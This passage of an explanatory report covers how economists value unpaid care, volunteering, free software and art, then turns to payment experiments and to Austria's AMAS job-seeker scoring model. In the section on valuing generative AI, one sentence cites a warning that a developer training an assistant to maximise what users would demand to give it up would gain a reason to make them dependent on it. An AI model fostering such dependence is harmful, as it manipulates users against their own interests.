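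Statistics Canada values an hour of unpaid household work at the average wage for the person's sex, age group and province, not at the person's own wage. This avoids valuing a lawyer's hour above a cleaner's because of their jobs, but it still values men's time above women's. In 2019, the average hour was valued before tax at $29.42 for a man and $25.77 for a woman, so Canadian women did 60.1% of the hours but were credited with only 56.9% of the value.

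The method also works poorly for people who aren't giving up a wage, such as a retired 80-year-old who nurses his wife. People aged 65 and over did 22% of the hours in the Canadian account. Most people that age have retired, but the account values their hours at about $25 each, based on the pay of people their age who still have jobs.

Folbre told Osmonbekov that it would be wrong to read high estimates as a case for returning to "the good old days", with people giving up paid work to do more at home. She said that unpaid work leaves the people who do it with little power, however valuable it is. She would rather see it shared more equally.

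### Pricing what care produces

All the wage methods measure what goes into care. Folbre's larger objection is that they leave out its results, such as better health, education, social ties and satisfaction with life. If two fathers each get ten hours of help a week, BEA's account values their care equally, even if one is thriving and the other has bedsores.

Output pricing comes closer, but it can only use the prices of services that somebody sells. Folbre suggests asking what the government would have to spend on nursing homes and foster homes if families stopped providing care. The payment US foster parents get for each child could serve as a price for parenting, but she points out that children in foster care run a high risk of poor emotional health. Foster care gives them a different and often worse childhood, so the payment can't be a full price for what good parents do.

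Economists can sometimes value results by the public money they save. In a well-known estimate that Folbre cites, high-quality programmes for disadvantaged children from birth to age five return 13% a year, partly through less crime and higher earnings. Bureaucracy Times reports a case more like home care. The US Department of Veterans Affairs pays stipends to people who look after disabled veterans, and according to a study that GAO cites, lower health care spending on those veterans largely offset the cost.

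Unpaid care saves public money, which gives a government a reason to support carers. But measuring the value of care by these savings leaves out care that saves none, such as what a daughter does to make her father's last year happier without shortening any hospital stay. Folbre insists that care also has value in itself, for both the person who gives it and the person who receives it, and that accounts should report some of its results in their own units rather than in money. Environmental accounts already do this when they record lost wetlands and extinct species alongside sums of money.

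National accountants can answer much of this, because GDP does not measure results either. It values a state school at its running costs, mostly teachers' pay, whether or not the pupils learn to read. If statisticians valued a mother's reading lessons by their lifelong benefits and a teacher's by her salary, the comparison would heavily favour the mother. Pricing both at cost at least treats them alike, and lets Bridgman compare home cooking with restaurants on equal terms.

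Accountants also have practical reasons for relying on inputs. Bridgman considers the hours the most important part of the calculation and the data on them good, whereas few countries have reliable figures on the results of care at home. Even the input-based account has been hard to keep up. BEA's previous estimates ended in 2020, though its *Household Production Economic Statistics* now promises periodic updates. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has explored its own measure but told GAO in March 2026 that it might lack the resources to finish one, according to Bureaucracy Times.

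Accountants leave the value of household work out of GDP because, they argue, including it would make GDP little more useful for economic policy. Folbre calls this argument circular, because policymakers can hardly take unpaid services into account while the figures stay in a separate table.

The accountants have the stronger argument about consistency. A cost-based figure is the right one for comparing how much work households do with how much restaurants or nurseries do. But it is a poor guide to how much a family would lose if the household work stopped, and calling it the "value" of care encourages people to read it as a measure of that loss.

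Folbre's complaint about separation is stronger when applied to the other supplementary accounts. The drafts for the 2025 System of National Accounts put unpaid household work in one account, health care in another, and education and training in a third. If a daughter's care keeps her father out of hospital, her hours appear in the household account and the lower spending appears in the health account, with nothing to connect them. A health minister looking for savings could easily credit the hospitals for the lower spending.

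## Valuing volunteering, free software and art

An hourly wage is a rough but usable measure of the value of cooking supper, because a family could hire a cook, whose hour would feed the same few people. This method works less well for volunteering, free software and art. A charity may use volunteers for work it would never pay for. An hour of programming may serve ten people or ten million. The time a composer spends on a song is a poor guide to its value to listeners.

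### Counting volunteers

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, defines volunteer work as "any unpaid, non-compulsory activity to produce goods or provide services for others". This includes doing a neighbour's shopping. According to the ILO's *Volunteer work measurement guide* (2021), it excludes help for the volunteer's own household or family, such as doing a parent's shopping. The definition also excludes court-ordered community service and volunteering that employees do during paid hours. It allows small cash payments, up to a third of local wages.

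The ILO recommends adding questions on volunteering to labour force surveys, the large household surveys used to produce unemployment figures. Interviewers ask about unpaid help given in the past four weeks to other people, organisations, the community and nature. If someone reports none, they ask about donated goods, because people who bake cakes for a school fair, for example, tend to remember giving the cakes but forget the time spent baking. They then collect details, including tasks and hours, on up to two activities. Anyone who gave at least an hour in total counts as a volunteer. People should answer for themselves, since much volunteering is so irregular that others in the household may not notice it.

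Time diaries can miss volunteering, just as they can miss care that comes in bursts. The ILO considers them unsuitable for counting volunteers, because most people volunteer less than once a month. Counting over four weeks misses fewer volunteers, but still leaves out many of those who volunteer less than once a month, who make up almost a third of Americans volunteering through organisations.

### What American volunteers are worth on paper

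The US Census Bureau and AmeriCorps, the federal agency for volunteering, ask about volunteering over a whole year instead. AmeriCorps' *Volunteering and Civic Life in America* (2024) reports that 75.7 million people, or 28% of Americans aged 16 and over, volunteered through an organisation between September 2022 and September 2023. They gave 4.99 billion hours, which AmeriCorps values at $167.2 billion. The agencies released a survey for 2025 on 1 December 2026, but the announcement in Newsroom America, *Census Bureau and AmeriCorps Release 2025 Civic Engagement and Volunteering Survey* (2026), doesn't include the number of volunteers or hours.

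The count of volunteers depends on how interviewers ask. In 2017 the agencies moved the volunteering question from the beginning of the questionnaire to the end, and the measured rate rose from 25% in 2015 to 30%. AmeriCorps attributes at least part of the rise to the move and thinks the true rate hardly changed. The rise was as large as the five-percentage-point recovery in volunteering that AmeriCorps reports between 2021 and 2023, when the question stayed in the same place.

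AmeriCorps' *Taking the Pulse of Our Nation's Civic Health* (2024) values 4.99 billion volunteer hours at $33.49 each, a rate published by Independent Sector, a coalition of US nonprofits. According to Independent Sector's *Volunteers Strengthen Communities and the Economy* (2026), the rate is the average hourly pay of private-sector workers below supervisor level, outside farming, plus fringe benefits. It is therefore a general price for American labour. Independent Sector says that an hour a doctor spends coaching Little League isn't worth a doctor's fee, and that the rate isn't designed for such cases. At the 2025 rate of $36.14, the same hours would be worth about $13 billion more.

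The ILO's own *Manual on the Measurement of Volunteer Work* (2011) recommends a more precise method, specialist replacement cost, which values each hour at the wage for the same task in the same industry. In the US wage data that the manual reproduces, managers earned an average of $48.23 an hour, and food preparation and serving workers earned $9.72. An hour on a charity's board would be worth about five times as much as an hour in its soup kitchen, whereas AmeriCorps gives both the same value. Neither result is obviously right, since the soup kitchen may need servers more than another board member.

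The rates are also inconsistent with those for housework. If a woman spends an hour driving her father, who lives with her, to hospital, a household account that uses a housekeeper's wage values that hour at about $17. If she spends it driving a stranger for a charity, AmeriCorps values it at $33.49. If she drives a neighbour as a favour, AmeriCorps' total doesn't include the hour.

### Favours between neighbours

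Far more people help their neighbours directly than volunteer through an organisation. AmeriCorps found that 137.5 million Americans, or 54%, helped their neighbours at least once in the year to September 2023, for example by house-sitting, lending tools or watching each other's children. The U.S. Census Bureau (2024) also lists mowing a neighbour's lawn and bringing groceries. About one person in ten helped a few times a week or more. AmeriCorps does not report hours or a dollar value for this help.

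The American Time Use Survey gives a rough idea of the size of the omission. It records an average of 9 minutes of informal help a day, or about 15 billion hours a year. At AmeriCorps' rate, that would be worth about $500 billion, three times the official figure for volunteering. This overstates neighbourliness because it includes help for relatives who live elsewhere. The survey's diaries also imply over 11 billion hours of organised volunteering, more than twice AmeriCorps' total. The difference may arise because people forget much of their volunteering when they look back over a year, or because volunteers are more willing than other people to fill in a time-use survey.

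Counting only organised help can also make a place look less generous than it is. Suppose the parents on a street take turns minding each other's children. If they set up a babysitting charity and carry on as before, the volunteering figures rise. A system that sent public money to areas with the most volunteers would reward them for formally organising help they already gave.

Even with perfect data on hours, a wage might not reflect the value of this work. It may be too high, because a food bank that gets its labour free might welcome thirty volunteers on a Saturday but would have paid only ten people to come. It may also be too low, as it can be for care, if a lonely man values a neighbour's visit partly because she chose to come.

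Replacement cost also leaves out what volunteers themselves gain. Some researchers have tried to value those gains, but the ILO's manual notes that they are hard to measure, which limits these attempts. Opportunity cost doesn't solve the problem, since the manual reports that some analysts assume volunteering replaces leisure and put that cost at zero.

### Code that thousands of companies share

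Open-source software is a nonmarket good because anyone may use, copy and change it without paying. Volunteers write some of it and companies pay employees to write some of the rest, so only part of it is an unpaid contribution. The Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* reports that the foundation has about 1,500 member companies.

*The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), a Harvard Business School working paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, estimates what it would cost to replace widely used open-source packages. According to The Decoder's *Open source and nearly 3000 developers are the digital foundation*, the data came from a census of the open-source code in companies' products and a record of the code that visitors use on companies' websites. Writing all the packages again once would cost an estimated $4.15 billion, which the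 paper calls the supply-side value. If every company that uses a package had to write its own version, the cost would be $8.8 trillion, the demand-side value. Willison (2025) quotes both figures from the paper's abstract.

Both figures are based on the cost of programmers' labour, which the researchers estimate from the number of lines of code. The gap between them comes from counting users. If package *i* costs *c*ᵢ to write and *n*ᵢ companies use it, then

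supply-side value = sum of *c*ᵢ

demand-side value = sum of *n*ᵢ × *c*ᵢ

Dividing $8.8 trillion by $4.15 billion gives about 2,100, which is the average number of companies that use each package, weighted by how much the package cost to write.

Suppose a retired programmer spends 100 hours writing a free program that prints sheet music for choirs, and 2,000 choirs use it. At $50 an hour, the same 100 hours of work could be valued at $5,000, the cost of writing the program once, or at $10 million, the cost if each choir had to write its own.

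One choir can copy another's free software program at almost no cost and without taking it from anyone, whereas a second helping of supper for one person leaves less for the others. Economists call goods like the program non-rival, and their total value grows with the number of users even if nobody does any more work. Sometimes each user's benefit grows too, because a new choir might report a fault that had annoyed everybody or share its scores in a format the other choirs can open.

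The choice of wage changed the value of an hour of adult care by up to 55% in the Canadian data, while the choice between counting authors and counting users changes the value of free software by a factor of about 2,100. A score that gives every unpaid hour the same weight *p* can't be right for both a program that one company uses and a program that thousands use. Raising *p* doesn't help, because it would also overvalue the many hours people spend on programs nobody else runs.

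### How far to trust the $8.8 trillion

The $8.8 trillion figure overstates what companies would lose if open-source software disappeared, because few of them would write their own copies. Most would buy the software from a firm that had written it once, share the cost with others or do without. For example, if a free program for printing sheet music cost $5,000 to write, 2,000 choirs would spend $10 million writing their own copies. If they could buy a commercial program for $60 instead, the free one saves them $120,000 in total. That is 24 times what it cost to write, but just over 1% of the $10 million.

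According to the paper's abstract, firms would have to spend "3.5 times more on software than they currently do" without open-source code. This must mean 3.5 times current spending, rather than an increase of that size. The Decoder puts worldwide software spending in 2020 at about $3.4 trillion, and adding $8.8 trillion makes $12.2 trillion, about 3.6 times as much.

Chad Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*, calls the paper "fundamentally flawed", though helpful in parts, and notes that the Linux Foundation sponsored the research. The foundation has an interest in a high figure, but its own summary gives a wide range for the demand-side value, from $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion. Even the lowest figure is over 600 times the replacement cost of $4.15 billion. The exact total is doubtful, but replacement cost clearly understates the value of widely shared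 code by a large margin.

*A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source* (2024) points out that valuing software by counting lines of code also ignores maintenance and non-technical labour. A volunteer who closes a security hole by changing one line adds almost nothing to the program's measured value, and one who tidies the code by deleting 500 lines reduces that value. Answering beginners' questions doesn't change the measured value, because it adds no code.

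### The arts account

BEA, which compiles the household production account, also publishes an account for the arts. It covers commercial and nonprofit organisations in 35 industry groups. The Arizona Commission on the Arts (2025) reports that these industries added $1.2 trillion to the economy in 2023, or 4.2% of GDP. That figure came out in April 2025, and BEA scheduled the next release for March 2026.

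The household satellite account adds production that GDP leaves out, while the arts satellite account gathers production that GDP already includes but spreads across many industries. BEA's *Arts and Cultural Production Satellite Account, U.S. and States, 2023* draws on the agency's national and regional accounts and on data specific to the arts. If an amateur choir hires a hall and buys sheet music, GDP includes both purchases but not the singing, so BEA needs no special rule to exclude the singing from its arts account.

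The exclusion isn't quite complete. In principle, the production boundary includes mugs a potter makes for her own kitchen and tomatoes a gardener grows to eat herself, but it excludes unpaid singing, acting and fiddle-playing.

Statisticians could extend the arts account by multiplying amateurs' hours by a musician's wage, but they would first have to decide which hours to count. Under Reid's third-person criterion, a fiddler is producing something when he performs at a village dance, but not when he plays alone in his kitchen for pleasure. His practice might count as either, since it improves the dance and he enjoys it. As with care, valuing his hours at a wage would also leave out how well he played. If he records a tune and puts it online, the tune becomes non-rival like the choir program, and his hours are an even poorer measure of its value.

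### Asking people what they would pay

When a cultural good has no price, economists can ask people what it is worth to them. In a contingent valuation survey, researchers describe a possible change, such as a free service starting to charge, and ask people what they would pay to keep the service. They then multiply the average answer by the number of people who benefit. *The Economic Value of Culture*, a study for Britain's culture department (DCMS), applies the method to regional museums. It covers visitors and also people who don't visit, since they may still be glad that a museum exists.

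Historic England, a public body for heritage, lists the results of one such exercise at four English museums. The researchers asked users about a monthly subscription that would let them continue to see the museum's digital offer and would help pay for new digital content. The average answers were:

| Museum | Average monthly payment |
|---|---|
| Derby Museum and Art Gallery | £3.27 |
| Great North Museum | £3.92 |
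| Bristol Museum and Art Gallery | £4.37 |
| Foundling Museum | £4.93 |

The question combined a purchase with a donation, so someone who rarely looked at the website might still have offered a few pounds to support the museum.

The differences between the museums matter because DCMS wants to apply the results of such surveys to museums that haven't had one. Using the other three museums' average of £4.41 as an estimate for Derby would overstate the figure Derby's users gave by 35%.

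### Whether the answers measure artistic value

*Measuring the value of culture*, a 2010 report to the same department, recommended these surveys for decisions about cultural policy. The Treasury's guide to judging public spending supports the method. A museum that wants money for a new building has to make a case the Treasury will accept, and a free museum without a figure for its benefits is at a disadvantage when competing for funding with a road scheme that has one.

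Critics doubt that answers to willingness-to-pay surveys measure the value of any particular art. ArtsProfessional, a British trade publication, reports on such surveys about galleries and theatres. Gallery visitors were willing to pay partly for their own experience and partly so that other people could enjoy the gallery. Those who didn't visit were willing to pay partly for the chance to go one day. For both galleries and theatres, people also offered money out of "a general 'warm glow' value for culture". A person moved mainly by warm glow might offer the same amount for a good theatre as for a mediocre one.

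Asking people what they would pay also raises technical problems. They may overstate the amount because no money changes hands, and a suggested amount can pull their answers towards it. They may react differently to a tax and a donation, and those with more money can offer more. *Applications of non-use values in the context of culture and heritage report*, another British government study, describes an experiment with people who did not visit the Natural History Museum. Researchers varied the amount of information people received and the use of cards listing possible payments, and tested scripts meant to make answers more realistic, including one that asks people to take an oath.

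Better survey questions can bring the answers closer to what people would really pay, but payment still doesn't measure artistic merit. A student who loves a gallery may be able to offer only £2 a month, while a banker who finds it mildly pleasant offers £20. People also can't put a sensible price on a kind of music they have never heard, so the surveys are a bad guide to which new work deserves support. Defenders can reply that a ministry only needs to know whether the public would miss the gallery, not whether one painter is better than another. The surveys are useful evidence of that, particularly if researchers also report how the answers vary with income.

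### Effort, savings and taking part

The choir program shows how far apart the methods can be when they value the same thing:

| Method | Value of the program | What the figure captures |
|---|---|---|
| The programmer's hours times her wage | $5,000 | Her effort |
| The price of the commercial program for each choir | $120,000 | What users save |
| The cost if each choir wrote its own | $10 million | What users would save if they couldn't buy or share a program |
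| What the choirs say they would pay | Depends on their answers and their budgets | Their benefit, plus any goodwill towards her |

None of these includes what the programmer got out of writing it. *Measuring Volunteering for the 2030 Agenda* (2022), a toolkit from the United Nations Volunteers programme, treats the social benefits of volunteering as something to measure in addition to its economic value. Researchers could ask the programmer what she would pay to continue the project, or the fiddler what he would pay to play at the dance. The answers would have the same weaknesses as those about museums, but they would at least concern the value of the activity to the person doing it.

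The distinction matters more once a machine can do the work. If an AI system wrote the same program in ten minutes, the choirs would save just as much and the labour cost would fall almost to nothing. An objective based on users' savings would score the two programs equally, and one that also subtracted labour costs would score the machine's higher. Either objective might be reasonable for the choirs, but both would leave out whether the programmer had wanted to write the program herself.

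## Experiments on pricing what people give for free

People who tell a survey what they would pay for a museum don't have to pay it, so they have little financial reason to answer carefully. Some economists have instead offered people real money to give up a free service, to find out how much they would accept. Other researchers have charged for something that used to be free, such as a teacher waiting with children whose parents are late, to test whether the price changes how people behave. Both kinds of experiment matter for an AI objective that assigns a money value to unpaid contributions, because the value must be measurable and using it must not damage the contribution.

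### Paying people to leave Facebook

In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (2019), Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers offered representative samples of American Facebook users in 2016 and 2017 between $1 and $1,000 to give up the site for a month. Each person saw one sum and could accept or refuse it. The researchers promised to carry out one choice in every 200, and to pay only after checking that the person had stayed off Facebook. This made exaggeration risky, because someone who valued the month at $30 but refused $50 to sound devoted could end up $20 worse off.

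A person's willingness to accept is the smallest payment they would take to go without something. The median for a month without Facebook was $48.49 in 2016 and $37.76 in 2017, but the margins of error are wide enough that the drop may be due to chance.

The same team asked a much larger sample of American internet users how much money they would want for giving up whole categories of service for a year, but didn't pay anyone to do it. The median amounts for 2017 ranged from $155 for instant messaging to $17,530 for search engines. These answers don't fit well with the results from real offers. In 2016 the median for a year without any social media was $205. At the price Facebook users demanded when the offers were real, that would cover little more than four months without Facebook alone. The larger sample probably included people who hardly use social media, which may explain some of the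 gap.

In a Dutch laboratory, the median student wanted €536 to give up WhatsApp for a month, because their family, friends and classmates all used it. That is the price of leaving while everyone else stays. A group of friends who left together might lose much less, since they could all move to another app.

### A month without friends

For *The Digital Welfare of Nations*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues made similar offers to 39,717 Facebook users in 13 countries in 2022. The median user wanted $31 to give up Facebook for a month, and the median ranged from $11 in Romania to $57 in Norway. The heaviest-using third spent almost 13 times as long on Facebook as the lightest-using third but valued it only about twice as highly, so hours are a weak guide to its value, as they are for free software.

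The offers were less binding in practice than they appeared, since only 113 of the 381 people selected to leave Facebook did so and collected their money. This was partly because the notice came by email and leaving took at least eight clicks. Several of the researchers also worked for Meta, which owns Facebook.

This study also included something people give each other for free. Respondents compared losing each of ten digital services with not meeting friends in person for a month, and on average they would sooner have given up seeing friends than Google Search. This is less bleak than it sounds, because friends can phone each other for a month and catch up afterwards, whereas many people can't do their jobs without a search engine. The answers were also noisy. The researchers excluded a third of the respondents who had to compare two sums of money, because they failed to rank the sums sensibly.

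### Asking for more than one would offer

Willingness to pay is the most a person would pay to get or keep something, and willingness to accept is the least they would take to give it up or go without it. The two should be nearly equal for a cheap item with close substitutes, but people usually ask for more than they would offer.

People often demand more to give something up than they would pay to keep it, partly because income limits what they can pay. A widower with a pension of $1,200 a month can't pay more than that for his daughter's visits, however much they mean to him, but nothing limits what he could demand for giving them up. The gap also grows when money can't buy a replacement, and many people mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers note that people who have never paid for a free service may also give a low figure in protest at the idea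 of paying.

Whether to measure willingness to accept or willingness to pay depends partly on what people already have. The Facebook experiments use willingness to accept because users already have access, and the same reasoning would apply to a father whose daughter already visits him. Using willingness to pay would make the value of her visits depend heavily on his income, a bias that also affects surveys about galleries.

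Willingness to accept reduces this bias but does not remove it. Across the 13 countries, valuations of the ten digital services were about 0.68% higher for each additional 1% of GDP per person. Within countries, richer and poorer users valued Facebook similarly. An objective that added up these dollar values would still count a month of Facebook as worth five times as much to a Norwegian as to a Romanian.

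### GDP-B and the value of free AI

If a woman buys shoes for $70 when she would have paid $100, she gains $30 of consumer surplus, but GDP counts only the $70. When a family stops buying encyclopaedias and reads Wikipedia instead, which volunteers write, GDP falls even though the family may be better informed.

In *GDP-B*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023) propose a companion measure that adds the benefits of new and free goods to GDP growth, and they use choice experiments to estimate those benefits. They estimate that Facebook added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to welfare growth, and that better smartphones added about 0.63.

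They also explain why they count digital services but not cooking or mowing the lawn. They say it would be natural to include such work later, but the United States already has an account for it, and it has probably changed much less over time. That is a fair reason to leave it out of a measure of growth, because household work worth trillions of dollars adds nothing to growth if its value stays the same from year to year. But an AI system weighing an hour of care against an hour of paid work needs the total value of household work, not its growth, and GDP-B does not yet include it.

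Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) applied the method to AI itself in *What is Generative AI Worth?*. In March 2026, they asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in return for a sum between $1 and $500. The choices were hypothetical, and nobody received any money. The average valuation was $124.50, which implies about $172 billion a year for 115 million users. The newest figure, from Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, is $183 billion for July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier. The value per user fell slightly after March, so the growth since then came from new users.

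The median user in March wanted about $11. The 13-country study calculated its total for Facebook by multiplying the median by the number of users. The same method here would give about $16 billion a year instead of $172 billion. The average is the right figure for a total, but it depends on a minority of enthusiasts and on the highest amount offered. About 12% of people refused $500. If they would also have refused $1,000, extending the offers that far would have raised the average by about $60, or nearly half. This problem would be much worse for close personal care. If many fathers would refuse any sum to stop seeing their daughters, the average value of a visit would depend mostly on the maximum the researchers chose.

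A high willingness to accept can also reflect dependence. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that AI systems can create or intensify the wants they satisfy. If a developer trained an assistant to maximise the payment people would demand to give it up, the developer would have a reason to make people unable to manage without it.

### The day-care fine

The amount of money one user would accept to leave Facebook doesn't change Facebook itself, but putting a price on another person's help may change that help, because people often respond differently to a favour than to a purchase.

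Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four, and when parents came late a teacher had to wait with the child for no extra pay. At the start of the fifth week, six centres chosen at random began to charge 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for each child whose parents came at least ten minutes late. They dropped the fine at the start of week 17. The average number of late arrivals per centre each week was:

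| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, during the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

When Israeli day-care centres fined parents for picking up their children late, lateness doubled, and it stayed high after the fine ended. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and parents rarely came more than half an hour late, so most late parents paid at least what a sitter would have cost for the same time. Parents used more of the teachers' time even though the centres charged its replacement cost or more.

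Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations and say that their data can't rule out either. Parents may have seen the teacher's waiting as a kindness they shouldn't abuse, until the fine turned it into a service they could buy. Cancelling the fine then only made the service free. The other explanation is that parents' feelings stayed the same but they learned more about the penalty. The contract didn't say what would happen to parents who were often late, and they may have feared something serious, such as losing their child's place, until they learned that the worst penalty was a small fine.

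Both explanations imply that the price changed behaviour, but only the first implies that it damaged a motive. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005), a follow-up by the same researchers, doesn't settle which is right. It repeated the design in ten centres and recorded each family separately. Lateness rose again in the fined centres, and rose further after the fine ended. The increase was largest among families who had often been late before. These families presumably had the weakest scruples about lateness and the most to gain from learning that the penalty was mild, so the result fits the second explanation at least as well as the first.

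A French town had the opposite result. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports that late pickups at the 32 children's centres in Asnières-sur-Seine fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013, after the town introduced a fine. Officials had first consulted parents and explained how lateness affected the staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Deschamps and Pénin plausibly credit these features, but the town introduced them all at once and had no comparison group, so nobody can tell which of them mattered.

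Online surveys that describe the day-care situation have also failed to reproduce the Haifa result. Respondents said that a fine would make them more punctual. Their answers are weak evidence of what a parent stuck at work at four o'clock would do, but the evidence for the Haifa effect still comes mainly from two small studies by the same two researchers.

### Pupils collecting for charity

In *Pay Enough*, Gneezy and Rustichini (1998) also tested payment for volunteers. On donation days in Israel, pupils collect door to door in pairs for causes such as cancer research, and the more houses they visit, the more they usually raise. The researchers divided 180 pupils aged about 16 into three groups of 30 pairs. All the pupils heard a talk about the cause's importance and were told that each pair's total would be made public. One group was offered no payment, the second was promised 1% of what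 they collected, and the third was promised 10%.

| Payment | Average collected per pair, in shekels | Pairs that collected nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 239 | 3 |
| 1% | 154 | 9 |
| 10% | 219 | 2 |

Paying pupils 1% of the donations they collected lowered the average collected per pair by 85 shekels, and raising the payment to 10% recovered 66 of those shekels. If the charity had paid the 10% itself, it would have kept about 197 shekels per pair, still less than it received from unpaid pupils.

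The evidence is only suggestive. A gap as large as that between no payment and 1% would arise by chance about one time in ten, and much of it came from pairs who hardly tried. But the same pattern appeared when 160 university students answered 50 questions from an aptitude test. They averaged 28.4 correct answers with no payment per answer, 23.1 when each correct answer earned a tenth of a shekel, and 34.7 when it earned a whole shekel.

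People who set the payments didn't expect this. Gneezy and Rustichini offered 25 other students a share of what a pair of pupils collected, and let them choose between an unpaid pair and one paid 1%. The 1% came out of the students' own share, but 19 of them chose the paid pair.

### Paying for blood

The most reassuring evidence comes from blood donation, where the worry about payment began. In 1970 the British social researcher Richard Titmuss argued that paying donors would reduce the supply of blood. According to Deschamps and Pénin, early studies of students found that moderate payments lowered the amount offered and larger ones raised it again. The World Health Organization has long said that blood should come from unpaid volunteers, because rewards might reduce donations and attract donors whose blood is less safe.

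*Economic Rewards to Motivate Blood Donations* (Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, *Science*, 2013) challenged that position. Macis explains in *When field studies diverge from lab experiments* that the older evidence came from uncontrolled studies and hypothetical questions, while newer studies of real donations found that rewards increased the supply without making the blood less safe.

*Rewarding Altruism?* (2011), the largest of Lacetera, Macis and Slonim's own experiments, involved nearly 100,000 people. Those offered a reward were more likely to give blood, and the effect grew with the reward's value. They also brought other people along. A separate study, whose abstract Blattman reproduces in *Markets in bloody everything*, covered nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives. Rewards attracted more donors without raising the share who were ineligible, but many of the extra donors had left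 neighbouring drives that offered nothing. A manager who looked at one drive alone would therefore have overestimated the benefit.

The size of the reward mattered here too. *The Effects of Information, Social and Economic Incentives*, by Iajya, Lacetera and colleagues, describes a randomised trial in Argentina in which only the more valuable rewards increased blood donations, again with no loss of safety. University of Toronto Mississauga's *Economic incentives increase blood donations with no safety effects, says UTM research* reports that a paid day off work in Italy raised annual donations by 40%, while a free cholesterol test had no positive effect. The weak rewards in these studies mostly failed to increase donations, whereas a small payment seems to have done harm among the Israeli pupils.

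### When payment weakens a motive

Payment crowds out a motive when it weakens people's existing reasons for doing something, and crowds it in when it strengthens those reasons. Donations can rise even when payment crowds out motives, because a large enough reward can outweigh the loss. This is probably why the size of the payment matters so much. The 10% payment may have weakened the pupils' motives as much as the 1% payment did, while giving them a stronger reason to keep knocking on doors.

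Taking the reward away is a better test, because only the motive is left. Lacetera and Macis (2012) found in *Time for Blood* that donors in Italy kept giving more often even after they stopped qualifying for the day off. This is evidence against lasting damage to the motive, and perhaps for crowding in, although the donors may simply have formed a habit. In the large American experiment, donations dipped briefly after the offer ended, partly because people had timed their donations to collect the reward.

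People's original motives also matter, because a reward can't weaken the generosity of someone who came only for a gift card. Lacetera and colleagues found that people who received a surprise reward were less likely to donate afterwards than people who received nothing. They didn't expect the reward, so it can't have attracted them, but it may have changed how some of them saw their own gift.

The evidence on public visibility is weaker. The teaching site Living Economics points out that hardly anyone in Haifa could see which parents came late, and that the fine appeared on the monthly bill with the ordinary fees, so paying carried little shame. The pupils' totals were to be made public, and a payment may have made a large total look less generous. But the totals were to be made public in all three groups, so the study can't separate the effect of visibility from that of money.

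### From small payments to family care

These experiments offered a few shekels, a gift card or at most a day's leave for acts that take minutes or hours. A daughter who looks after her father for six years has a much stronger motive than a pupil collecting for charity, and gives up far more. Her motive may be too strong for a payment to weaken, or she may find the payment insulting. If she has cut her working hours to care for him, the payment may allow her to continue.

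The experiments also tested offers and charges that people knew about. A household satellite account values the daughter's hours without paying her or charging anyone, so the day-care result gives little reason to expect that publishing the figure would change what she does. Using the figure within a family could have a different effect. Suppose a household assistant tallied two sisters' care for their father at $17 an hour and suggested every month that the one who had done less pay the other. The sister who visited less might decide that $17 an hour was a fair price for staying at home. The other might be glad to have her work recognized at last, or she might start counting her hours.

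## Algorithms trained on employment, spending and benefit records

Public agencies, hospitals and employers keep detailed records of wages, bills and benefits, and some use models trained on those records to decide who gets help or a job interview. The records seldom include unpaid care itself, only its side effects, such as a year without wages or an absence of bills for home help.

A system built on administrative records can fail because the data are wrong, because the label (the recorded outcome the model learns to predict) is a poor substitute for what people care about, or because the decision rule makes bad use of a sound prediction. Each fault needs a different repair. Better data won't fix a hospital's model if it predicts the wrong outcome. If an agency gives the least support to job seekers with the worst prospects, they won't benefit from a better label.

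### What the Austrian model predicted

In 2016, Austria's public employment service, the AMS, began work on a model of job seekers' chances of finding work, later known as AMAS. *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018) documented how it worked. For each person, the model predicted the short-term chance of at least 90 days of unsubsidised employment in the next seven months and the long-term chance of at least 180 days in the next two years.

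The model started from a reference person, a man under 30 with Austrian citizenship, no more than compulsory schooling and a steady work record. It added or subtracted a weight for each way a job seeker differed from him, then converted the sum into a probability. The reference man's short-term chance was 52%. Being a woman subtracted 0.14 from the sum, and having care duties subtracted another 0.15 for women but nothing for men.

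The weights are easier to judge in whole cases. The people in this table are all 35-year-old Austrians who finished an apprenticeship, work in services, live where jobs are easiest to find, and have had one short spell of unemployment in the past four years. The chances come from putting them through the published short-term equation:

| Job seeker | Sum of weights | Short-term chance | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
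| Man, with or without care duties | 0.90 | 71% | High |
| Woman without care duties | 0.76 | 68% | High |
| Woman with care duties | 0.61 | 65% | Middle |
| Man who worked less than three-quarters of the time | 0.16 | 54% | Middle |
| Woman with care duties who worked less than three-quarters of the time | −0.13 | 47% | Middle |

This is the wrong-sign error, since care lowers the score of the woman who gives it. The penalty for little recent employment was a larger part of the problem. Someone with fewer than 1,028 days of ordinary employment in the previous four years lost 0.74, about five times as much as a woman lost for having care duties. That penalty applied to men too, so a son who had left work for two of those years to nurse his mother would also have lost 0.74.

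Some returning carers would have gone through a separate model for people with fragmented work records, and the documentation doesn't list that model's weights. The published equation also simplifies the procedure the AMS actually used, as Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*.

### How a lower score could bring more help

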